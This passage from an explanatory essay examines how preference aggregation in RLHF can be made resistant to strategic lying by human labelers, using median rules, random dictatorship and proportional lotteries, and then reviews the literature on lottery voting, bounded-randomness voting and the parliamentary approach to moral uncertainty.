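Kleine Buening and colleagues add such a restriction and replace the average with a median. They assume that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Suppose three labelers put weights of 3, 1 and −10 on humor. The average is −2, so a method that maximizes total value makes the model as humorless as possible. The median is 1, so using it makes the model as funny as possible. If the third labeler claims a weight of −100, the average falls to −32 but the median stays at 1. Only the sign of the median matters,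 so the method is in effect a majority vote on each feature, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference.

This argument assumes that the method knows the reported weights exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from n noisy comparisons per labeler, so it builds a range of plausible weights for each person and chooses the model that does best in the worst case over all the medians these ranges allow. Estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which creates some room for manipulation. With d features, the most a labeler can gain by lying is of order

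κ · √(d/n)

where κ is large if the labeler's comparisons say little about some of the models that the method might produce. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound. If everyone is honest, the loss in average value is at most of order

√(d/k) + C · k · √(d/n)

where C measures how well the comparisons cover the best model. Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors. The second term contains an extra k, so going from 100 to 1,000 labelers requires 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep it the same size.

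The first term is meant to vanish as the number of labelers grows, but it does so only if the median approaches the average. That happens if people's weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not in general. If 60% of people put a weight of 1 on humor and 40% a weight of −2, the median is 1 and the average is −0.2, however many people take part. The assumption about features is also strong, because a model can hardly give much more detail without giving longer answers.

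### Following a random person on every choice

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that chooses between two options at a time, such as two answers to a prompt or two patients waiting for a kidney. They call each pair a query. People's values are again linear in the options' features, and the model has its own feature weights. If the first option scores r higher than the second under the model's weights, the model picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r)).

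They summarize the model by its impact, a list with one number per feature:

impact = average over queries of (chance of picking the first option − 1/2) · (first option's features − second option's features)

A person's expected welfare, compared with a model that flips a coin on every query, is the sum of their weights, each multiplied by the corresponding component of the model's impact. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer individual queries differently.

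Suppose Ann and Bob will use a model that answers three equally common queries. In the first, one answer has an extra unit of detail; in the second, an extra unit of warmth; and in the third, an extra unit of both. Ann gives detail a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of −1, while Bob gives detail −1 and warmth 3.

| First answer has more | Extra value to Ann | Extra value to Bob | Chance of first answer, following a random person | Chance of first answer, single model |
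|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 3 | −1 | 50% | 68% |
| Warmth | −1 | 3 | 50% | 68% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 100% | 82% |

Random dictatorship has the same expected impact whether it draws Ann or Bob once and always follows that person, or draws again for each query. Only the query on which they agree contributes to the expected impact, since the other two are even coin flips, so the impact is 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6 for each feature. Ann's expected welfare is 3 · 1/6 − 1 · 1/6 = 1/3, and Bob's is also 1/3.

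A single model with a weight of about 0.756 on each feature has the same impact. It picks the first answer with probability 68% on the first two queries and 82% on the third. Its impact for detail is 1/3 · (0.18 + 0.32) = 1/6, and its impact for warmth is the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a model always exists unless the target lies on the edge of what any model can do, in which case a sequence of models can get as close to it as desired. The single model's varied answers replace the lottery, so a developer doesn't need to store a separate model for each person and draw among them.

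The single model is equivalent only on average, though. Ann and Bob agree on the third query, but the single model still gives them the answer they both like less 18% of the time. It compensates with more detail and warmth on the other two queries. If the features leave out something people care about, the extra detail and warmth may not make up for the worse answers.

Following a random person is strategyproof here because a person's welfare is a sum over queries. On each query, voting for the answer you prefer can only make it more likely, and your vote doesn't affect other queries. The argument works for any fixed chances of being drawn, even if people don't know them. It also works for other rules, such as a majority vote on each query. The theorem that singles out random dictatorship doesn't rule out these other rules, because it assumes that people may have any preferences over the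 possible outcomes, whereas preferences here have to be linear in the features.

In this example, ensuring honest votes makes the outcome much worse for Ann and Bob. A model that always gave the first answer would be worth 2/3 to each of them, twice what random dictatorship gives them. Each would give up a little on one query to gain a lot on another, but their votes don't show how much they care about each query.

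### Pooled labels as a random labeler

Ordinary RLHF fits one set of feature weights to all the comparisons together, without tracking who gave which label. At the best fit, the options the model would pick contain, on average, the same amount of each feature as the options the labelers picked. These averages determine the impact, so Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that if the queries in training and in use have the same distribution, the fitted model has the same impact as drawing a random labeler for each query and following that person's choice.

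If Ann and Bob label all three queries without mistakes, the pooled labels favor the first answer 50%, 50% and 100% of the time. Fitting one model to these labels gives the same weights of 0.756 as above. Pooled RLHF therefore approaches a strategyproof rule as labelers become more decisive. That rule is a random dictatorship if each labeler's share of the labels is the same on every query.

This is compatible with the finding that existing methods are open to manipulation, because the two results make different assumptions, including about what the developer does with the fitted rewards. In the example with the 45% group, drawing a random person and a random pair of answers produces the Borda-proportional lottery, which is strategyproof. It gives a, b and c with probabilities 43%, 40% and 17%. The lie changes these to 28%, 40% and 32%, so it only moves 15 percentage points from the liars'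 second choice to their last. A fitted model that samples its choices has the same probabilities. The lie succeeded earlier because the developer used the same rewards but always gave the answer with the highest reward. Standard RLHF is closer to that, since it trains the model to produce answers with high rewards, with only a penalty that keeps it near the reference model.

Labelers can also gain by exaggerating when their choices are noisy and reveal how strongly they feel, as Kleine Buening and colleagues and Gölz and colleagues assume. Suppose Ann and Bob label with the same choice formula as the model. On the query about warmth, Ann honestly picks the warmer answer 27% of the time, because she only weakly prefers the other one. If she instead always picks the answer she prefers, on every query, her expected welfare rises from 0.33 to 0.44 and Bob's falls from 0.33 to 0.23. If Bob does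 the same, both return to 0.33. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this kind of exaggeration always benefits the labeler when labels are noisy. In practice, it means hiding one's doubts, which is less harmful than reporting the opposite of what one thinks.

The equivalence also requires the training queries to match the ones users ask. Suppose the developer trains on all three queries, but users only ask the one about warmth. With honest labels, the model gives the warmer answer 68% of the time. Ann can lower this to 50% by lying about a query users never ask, picking the second answer where the first has more of both features. Every training query then splits evenly, so the fitted weights drop to zero. Limited data causes the same problem on a smaller scale, because a finite sample of training queries never matches future ones exactly.

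Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof only under conditions that developers of language models seldom meet. The result is more useful as guidance for developers who want honest labels. They can ask for plain choices on the kinds of queries users will bring, then have the model sample instead of maximizing.

### The loss on real preferences

There is no limit to how badly random dictatorship can do in this setting. Suppose one person in 100 gains 100 from the first answer to a query, while each of the others loses 1. Always giving the first answer maximizes total welfare, but random dictatorship gives it only 1% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. This result is worse than the 1/k bound because welfare here is measured relative to a coin flip instead of from zero, so a person's welfare can be negative.

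Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured the loss on four sets of real choices. They estimated each person's feature weights from their own comparisons, then compared uniform random dictatorship with the model that maximizes total welfare. The average majority lead in the table is the gap between the shares of people on each side of a query, averaged over queries. The last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices left out of the estimate.

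| Choices about | Average majority lead | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Answers from an AI | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The loss grows as people disagree more. When most queries have a large majority, a randomly drawn person usually votes the same way as the group. The data did not include the extreme case, where one person with an intense preference faces a mildly opposed crowd.

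Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The data on AI answers come from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset, each with at least 20 comparisons, but the data on food choices come from only 19 people connected with one charity. For the self-driving car dilemmas, the estimated weights predicted choices barely better than chance, and did worse than chance on a score that penalizes confident mistakes. The 41.8% loss is therefore relative to preferences that the researchers could hardly measure.

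Averages also don't show that, in the AI data, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the model that maximizes total welfare each leave some people worse off than coin flips would. When people's choices are nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spreads welfare most evenly of the three, because each person's preferences decide some of the queries.

A developer can instead require that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen level, such as what they would get from coin flips. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to maximizing total welfare with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall short. It removes the harm but lowers average welfare somewhat, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflict with everyone else's. But the extra weight depends on what people report, so someone can gain influence by exaggerating how badly the model treats them.

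### Limiting a group to roughly its size

A language model usually has many possible answers to choose from, and a developer might want each answer's probability to match the share of people who like it best. This is random dictatorship over the full list of answers. Kim and colleagues show that pooled comparisons between pairs of answers don't contain enough information to implement this rule. In one population, a third of the people rank a, b, c, a third rank b, a, c, and a third rank c, a, b. In another, two thirds rank a, b, c and the rest rank c, b, a. In both, two thirds of people prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. Random dictatorship gives each answer probability 1/3 in the first population, but gives b probability 0 in the second.

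Following a random labeler avoids this problem only because it settles one pair at a time. A developer who records who gave each label could also reconstruct people's favorites. Kim and colleagues work without that information. They note that everyone whose favorite is x prefers x in every comparison, so the share of such people is at most u(x), the share of people who prefer x in its worst comparison. Their method makes each answer's probability proportional to u(x). In both populations above, u is 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, so a gets probability 1/2 and b and c get 1/4 each.

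An answer's probability is always at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the u values. The sum here is 4/3, so every answer gets at least three quarters of its share. The guarantee weakens as the list of answers grows. With m answers, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always give every answer more than 2/m of its share.

A group with share w can raise its favorite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, however its members lie. For the 45% group in the first example, this general limit is 72.5%. A tighter limit is u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the value for the group's favorite, and it equals 45% here. The table shows what burying alternative a achieves under different rules.

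| Rule | Honest chances of a, b, c | After the 45% group buries a |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the learned reward | 100%, 0, 0 | 0, 100%, 0 |
| Nash learning | 100%, 0, 0 | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 44%, 36%, 20% | 30%, 45%, 25% |
| Random person on a random pair | 43%, 40%, 17% | 28%, 40%, 32% |
| Random dictatorship | 30%, 45%, 25% | 30%, 45%, 25% |

The method of Kim and colleagues isn't strategyproof. The liars gain 9 percentage points for their favorite, and they benefit from lying if they value a at less than about 0.64, on a scale where c is 0 and b is 1. But they can't control the outcome, whereas they can when the model maximizes the reward.

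Kim and colleagues used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies to measure how much a group could raise its favorite's probability of being chosen by lying. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points for RLHF, 1.2 for Nash learning and 0.09 for one version of their method. However, the most proportional version of their method made less popular choices, which beat a randomly drawn movie in 60% of comparisons, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice. A setting moves the method gradually toward majority rule, which raises the win rate and lowers the guaranteed share.

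The evidence from language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model to answer questions about favorite colors, using 1,000 simulated people and ten colors. Even the most proportional version of their method gave one color only 9% of its share of first choices, though the standard method gave one color almost nothing. In another test, 80% of the group wanted a different level of expertise in the answers from the other 20%. The two methods were almost equally proportional there, with minimum shares of 14% and 13%.

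### Fake labelers and the choice of weights

Strategyproofness doesn't stop someone from taking part more than once. In a pool of 2,387 labelers with equal chances, one person decides 0.04% of the queries. With 100 fake accounts, the same person decides about 4%. Recruiting 100 like-minded friends has the same effect, and none of them needs to lie about an answer.

How much fake accounts matter depends on the voting rule. Suppose 60 people prefer one answer and 40 prefer another. Under a majority vote, 20 fake accounts on the smaller side only produce a tie, but 21 reverse the result. Under random dictatorship, those 21 accounts raise the smaller side's chance from 40% to just over 50%. Each account raises the chance only slightly, but there is always a reason to add another.

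Screening can give people a new reason to lie, because their chances of being drawn may then depend on what they report. If a developer removes accounts with unusual labels, honest people with unusual opinions have a reason to hide them. Identity checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on the preferences people report.

Someone must also decide how much weight each person gets. In pooled RLHF, this decision is implicit in who enters the labeling pool and how many comparisons each person contributes. A labeler who supplies ten times as many labels as another on every query has ten times the influence. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. Their proof of strategyproofness holds for any fixed weights, including weights that let one person chosen by the developer make every decision.

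## Is a decision by lot acceptable, and can it use less chance?

Under random dictatorship, voters can't gain by voting dishonestly, but they also have to accept the result. Amar's *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984) offered the method as a thought experiment for electing legislatures. Each district votes as usual, officials draw one ballot at random, and the candidate on that ballot takes the seat. Amar noted that nobody had ever used the method.

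### The case for drawing a ballot

Suppose a party has 5% support in each of 100 districts. Under majority rule it wins no seats. Under lottery voting it has about a 90% chance of winning between two and eight seats, and a chance below 0.6% of winning none. A 40% minority spread evenly across the districts would win about 40 seats instead of none. Redrawing the boundaries can't change a party's expected number of seats, as long as every district has the same number of voters. Under majority rule, by contrast, a party with 26% of the voters can control the legislature by winning just over half the votes in just over half the districts.

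A vote for a hopeless candidate isn't wasted, since every ballot has the same chance of deciding the seat. Politicians also have a reason to court voters they don't need for a majority. In one of Amar's examples, an incumbent with 60% support considers a policy that has a 90% chance of attracting another 30% of the voters and a 10% chance of losing half of the existing supporters. Under majority rule, the incumbent is safe and would be foolish to try it. Under lottery voting, the policy raises the incumbent's chance of re-election from 60% to 84%.

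Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, extends the idea to groups that vote directly on what to do. If five of nine people always vote together, the votes of the other four never matter. Letting one randomly drawn ballot decide gives all nine the same chance of determining the outcome. Saunders also imagines a society where three quarters of the people always prefer the cheaper option and one quarter the more beautiful one. Over four decisions, majority rule satisfies the larger group every time. Lottery voting satisfies the smaller group once on average, while tossing a coin each time would satisfy it twice on average, which is too often for a quarter of the population.

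That is only an average, and the smaller group still has a 32% chance of losing all four decisions. Lottery voting also satisfies fewer people overall. If the same five people oppose the same three on eight decisions, majority rule gives people their way 40 times in total, but never anyone in the smaller group. If each group instead wins its proportional share of the decisions, the total falls to 34, but everyone gets their way sometimes. Saunders thinks this reduction is worth accepting only where a minority would otherwise lose every time. If people are in the majority on some issues and the minority on others, majority rule is already fair and satisfies more of them.

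### Objections to the draw

The most obvious danger is that an option almost everyone rejects can win. Saunders answers that courts can strike down policies that violate people's rights, that a group can require an option to have at least 10% of the votes, and that many people vote for extremists only as a protest, expecting the extremists to lose. The last point is a guess about how voters would adapt. The first two are safeguards that could work, but they affect honest voting differently. If a court removes unacceptable options before the vote, random dictatorship over the remaining options is still strategyproof. A threshold brings back wasted votes, so someone whose favorite option is likely to fall below 10% has a reason to vote for a different one.

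Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank a first, 36 rank b first and 9 rank c first. With a 10% threshold, c is eliminated, and b wins with probability 36/91, or 39.6%. A supporter of c who prefers b to a can raise this to 37/92, or 40.2%, by ranking b first instead. Amar's proposal has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it includes a threshold of about 1% to stop people from voting for themselves in the hope of winning the office.

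Another objection is that nobody can give the losers a reason for losing. If debate turns an even split into a 75–25 majority, the larger side seems to have won the argument, yet it may lose the draw. Saunders replies that the argument did not convince the other 25, and that debate can also fail to change the result under majority rule. If opinion moves from 90–10 to 60–40, the smaller side has clearly been more persuasive. It still loses under majority rule, while lottery voting raises its chance of winning from 10% to 40%.

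The reply is convincing when the two sides simply want different things, but much weaker when the question has a correct answer. If 101 people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time and a randomly drawn voter only 60%. Saunders doubts that political decisions often meet these conditions, but agrees that lottery voting suits conflicts of interest better than disputes about facts.

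People also have to trust the draw. Amar asks how officials could prevent rigging, or even the appearance of it, and leaves the question open. The paper's best precedent is jury service. By 1977, 33 US states and the District of Columbia drew their lists of potential jurors at random. But a rigged jury list may look suspicious because it contains many names, whereas if a candidate with 10% of the votes wins a single draw, the result looks the same whether the cause was luck or fraud. A recount can't settle the matter because a second draw may produce a different winner, so observers would have to check the draw as it happens. Saunders expects lottery voting to work best where people trust one another and little is at stake, as when friends choose a restaurant.

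### One draw or many

Amar would not elect a governor by lot. If 2% of voters support eccentrics, a legislature of 50 will have about one eccentric member, who can do little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyze a state. If all 50 US states drew their governors this way, there would be a 64% chance that at least one state would get an eccentric.

The same calculation applies to a group that votes repeatedly. The table shows how likely an option is to win at least once in a series of independent draws.

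| Share of voters who support the option | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |

A film club that draws a ballot every week can ignore these figures. A film that only 1% of the members want will probably win within two years, but each draw settles only one week's film. Over many draws, each group's share of the wins approaches its share of the votes. An option with 40% support has about a 97% chance of winning between 30 and 50 of 100 draws. This averaging is also why a single AI model can stand in for a lottery over many people's choices. A group that decides only once gets no averaging, so its case for a draw rests entirely on the fairness of the chances.

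Irreversible outcomes are different because their supporters need to win only once. Suppose a town votes every year on whether to sell its only park to a developer, and 10% of the voters always want to sell. Majority rule keeps the park. Under lottery voting, the town has a 65% chance of selling it within ten years and a 90% chance within 22 years. If the votes continue and support stays the same, an irreversible option will almost surely win eventually, however few people want it.

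Amar rejects lottery voting on individual bills for a related reason: the losers could propose the same bill again the next day. Saunders suggests protecting each decision for a period that the group sets by a separate, simultaneous vote. Voters would have to choose a length before knowing which side will win, so they would have reason to choose a moderate one. But a protection period only slows the process. With a vote every ten years, the town would still have a 10% chance of losing its park each decade. To avoid this risk, a group has to exclude irreversible options before the vote.

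### Why an honest rule can't be more decisive

Many of these objections would no longer be convincing if the rule used chance only when the vote was close. If 99 of 100 voters rank x first, electing x for certain seems better than leaving a 1% chance that another alternative wins.

Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that if a rule satisfies a unanimity condition and does not leave "too much" to chance, it is either dictatorial or manipulable in a sense that Barberà calls uniform. Benoît (2002), in *Strategic manipulation in voting games when lotteries and ties are permitted*, proved a similar theorem for rules that may use full information about how voters rank lotteries, so richer ballots don't solve the problem. Benoît uses a condition called near unanimity, which requires an option to win for certain if all but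 one voter rank it first.

Gibbard's theorem shows why this is impossible when ballots contain only rankings. Suppose there are at least three options and a strategyproof rule satisfies near unanimity.

1. The rule must also elect a unanimous favorite, so it is a random dictatorship.
2. If Kim is the only voter who does not rank x first, Kim's favorite wins with exactly the probability of drawing Kim. Near unanimity requires this to be zero.
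3. The same is true of every other voter. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so no such rule exists.

A strategyproof rule that is also unanimous can elect an option that all but one voter rank last, because the remaining voter may rank it first. Lederer concludes from Benoît's result that every strategyproof rule can do this, but the random-pair rule is an exception. With three or more voters, it gives such an option zero probability because the option loses every head-to-head vote. Chance can instead make this rule pass over even a unanimous favorite.

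A group willing to give up strategyproofness could leave less to chance by drawing three ballots instead of one. If at least two of the three name the same option, it wins. If all three differ, one of them, picked at random, decides. In a large electorate split 99 to 1 between two options, this lowers the less popular option's chance of winning from 1% to 0.03%. Over 100 such decisions, its chance of winning at least once falls from 63% to 3%.

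But suppose a voter ranks y first, x second and z third, and officials draw this voter's ballot along with one for x and one for z. An honest ballot gives each option a probability of one third. Naming x instead makes x certain to win, which is better for the voter if x is worth more than the average of y and z. The lie can help because it takes probability from z as well as y, whereas under random dictatorship it could only take probability from y. The three-ballot rule is still weakly strategyproof by Brandt and Lederer's test for rules based on first choices, because any lie that changes the lottery makes the voter's favorite less likely to win. Lederer's decisive rules for voters with a clear favorite make a similar trade-off.

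### Drawing from a short list

Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) limit the form of the lottery in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*. They use the ballots to make a list of fixed length, in which an option may appear more than once, and then draw one entry with equal chances. They compare this to ancient Rome, which elected two consuls a year who took turns leading. Anyone can read the list before the draw to see which options might win. The researchers point out that voters may be uneasy about a lottery that gives even widely unacceptable candidates a chance.

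They prove that lists of some fixed length can achieve a metric distortion below 3, however many voters and options there are. Without chance, 3 is the best possible. Their rule builds its lists by sampling from maximal lotteries and stable lotteries. They also show that any option a maximal lottery can select has a total distance of at most about 8.1 times the best option's. This limits the damage from an unlucky draw, whereas random dictatorship has no such fixed limit.

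Jia and Peng (2026) show in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* that a list of 164 entries is enough to get the distortion below 3. By their formula, 802 entries keep it below 2.79 and 10,000 keep it below 2.62, and the bound approaches 2.5 as the list grows. That limit comes from Frank's equal mix of maximal lotteries and Integrated Veto. Jia and Peng can't copy the mix directly, because it may give a terrible option a tiny probability, and every option on a list of K entries has a probability of at least 1/K. They therefore first remove the options that Integrated Veto eliminates early, which adds little distortion and leaves only options whose own distortion is bounded.

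Making honest voting safe is not a goal of either paper, and these rules can't do so in a large electorate with three or more options. No strategyproof rule has a distortion below that of uniform random dictatorship, which approaches 3 as the electorate grows, and these rules have a lower one. A short list that made honesty safe and always elected a unanimous favorite would have to be a random dictatorship. On a list of K entries, each voter's chance of being drawn would be a multiple of 1/K, so at most K voters could have influence.

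With 10,000 voters and 164 entries, at least 9,836 people would have no say, and the distortion would be at least 123. The organizers could choose by lot which voters have a say, but that would bring back the randomness the short list was supposed to remove.

### An imagined lottery

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, try to get the benefits of a lottery without running one. They suggest that a person unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This procedure, which they call proportional chances voting, works like uniform random dictatorship, except that the delegates can agree on a compromise first.

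The method is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Suppose 60 delegates represent a theory on which option a is worth 1, b is worth 0 and a compromise c is worth 0.8. Another 40 represent a theory on which a is worth 0, b is worth 1 and c is worth 0.8. If the option with the most votes wins, the 60 delegates can secure option a and have no reason to bargain. If a randomly drawn vote decides and everyone votes for their favorite, the larger group expects 0.6 and the smaller one 0.4. Both groups would rather be certain of getting c, so they have a reason to agree that all 100 delegates will vote for it.

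A real draw could still select an option that hardly any delegates support. Newberry and Ord therefore let the delegates bargain and vote as if there will be a draw, but then choose the option with the most votes, which is c in the example.

They apply the method to Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her confidence among four theories.

| Delegates | What the theory holds | Acceptable dinners |
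|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30 | The welfare of animals such as pigs matters too, but not that of clams | Linguine with clams |
| 20 | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine or lentil curry |
| 10 | The welfare of all animals matters | Lentil curry |

Without bargaining, linguine could win with 50 votes. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the linguine, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. This is a judgment rather than a calculation, since the example does not specify how strong each theory's preferences are. Some decisions need neither a draw nor a parliament. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, describes dividing charitable donations in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend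 each charity. Kira can't divide the decision this way, because only one dinner can be ordered.

The imagined draw protects a minority only if there is a good enough compromise. If c were worth 0.5 to the larger group in the earlier example, that group would prefer its 60% chance of getting a, so it would vote for a. Option a would then win for certain, and the minority would lose the 40% chance that a real draw would have given it.

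Agreements also have to be binding. Once the others have promised to vote for c, each delegate does better by secretly voting for their own favorite, in case their ballot is the one drawn. Promises to compromise are therefore hard to keep under random dictatorship, for the same reason that honest voting is safe. Saunders worries that lottery voting could reward extreme demands, and suggests public ballots so that groups can see whether others keep their word.

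The method depends above all on the delegates believing that the winner will be drawn by lot. If the 60 delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would have no reason to give up option a for option c. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would eventually realize they were being deceived. Since their delegates are imaginary, they stipulate that the delegates don't know, and they suggest that a similar stipulation could deal with the incentive to misrepresent preferences.
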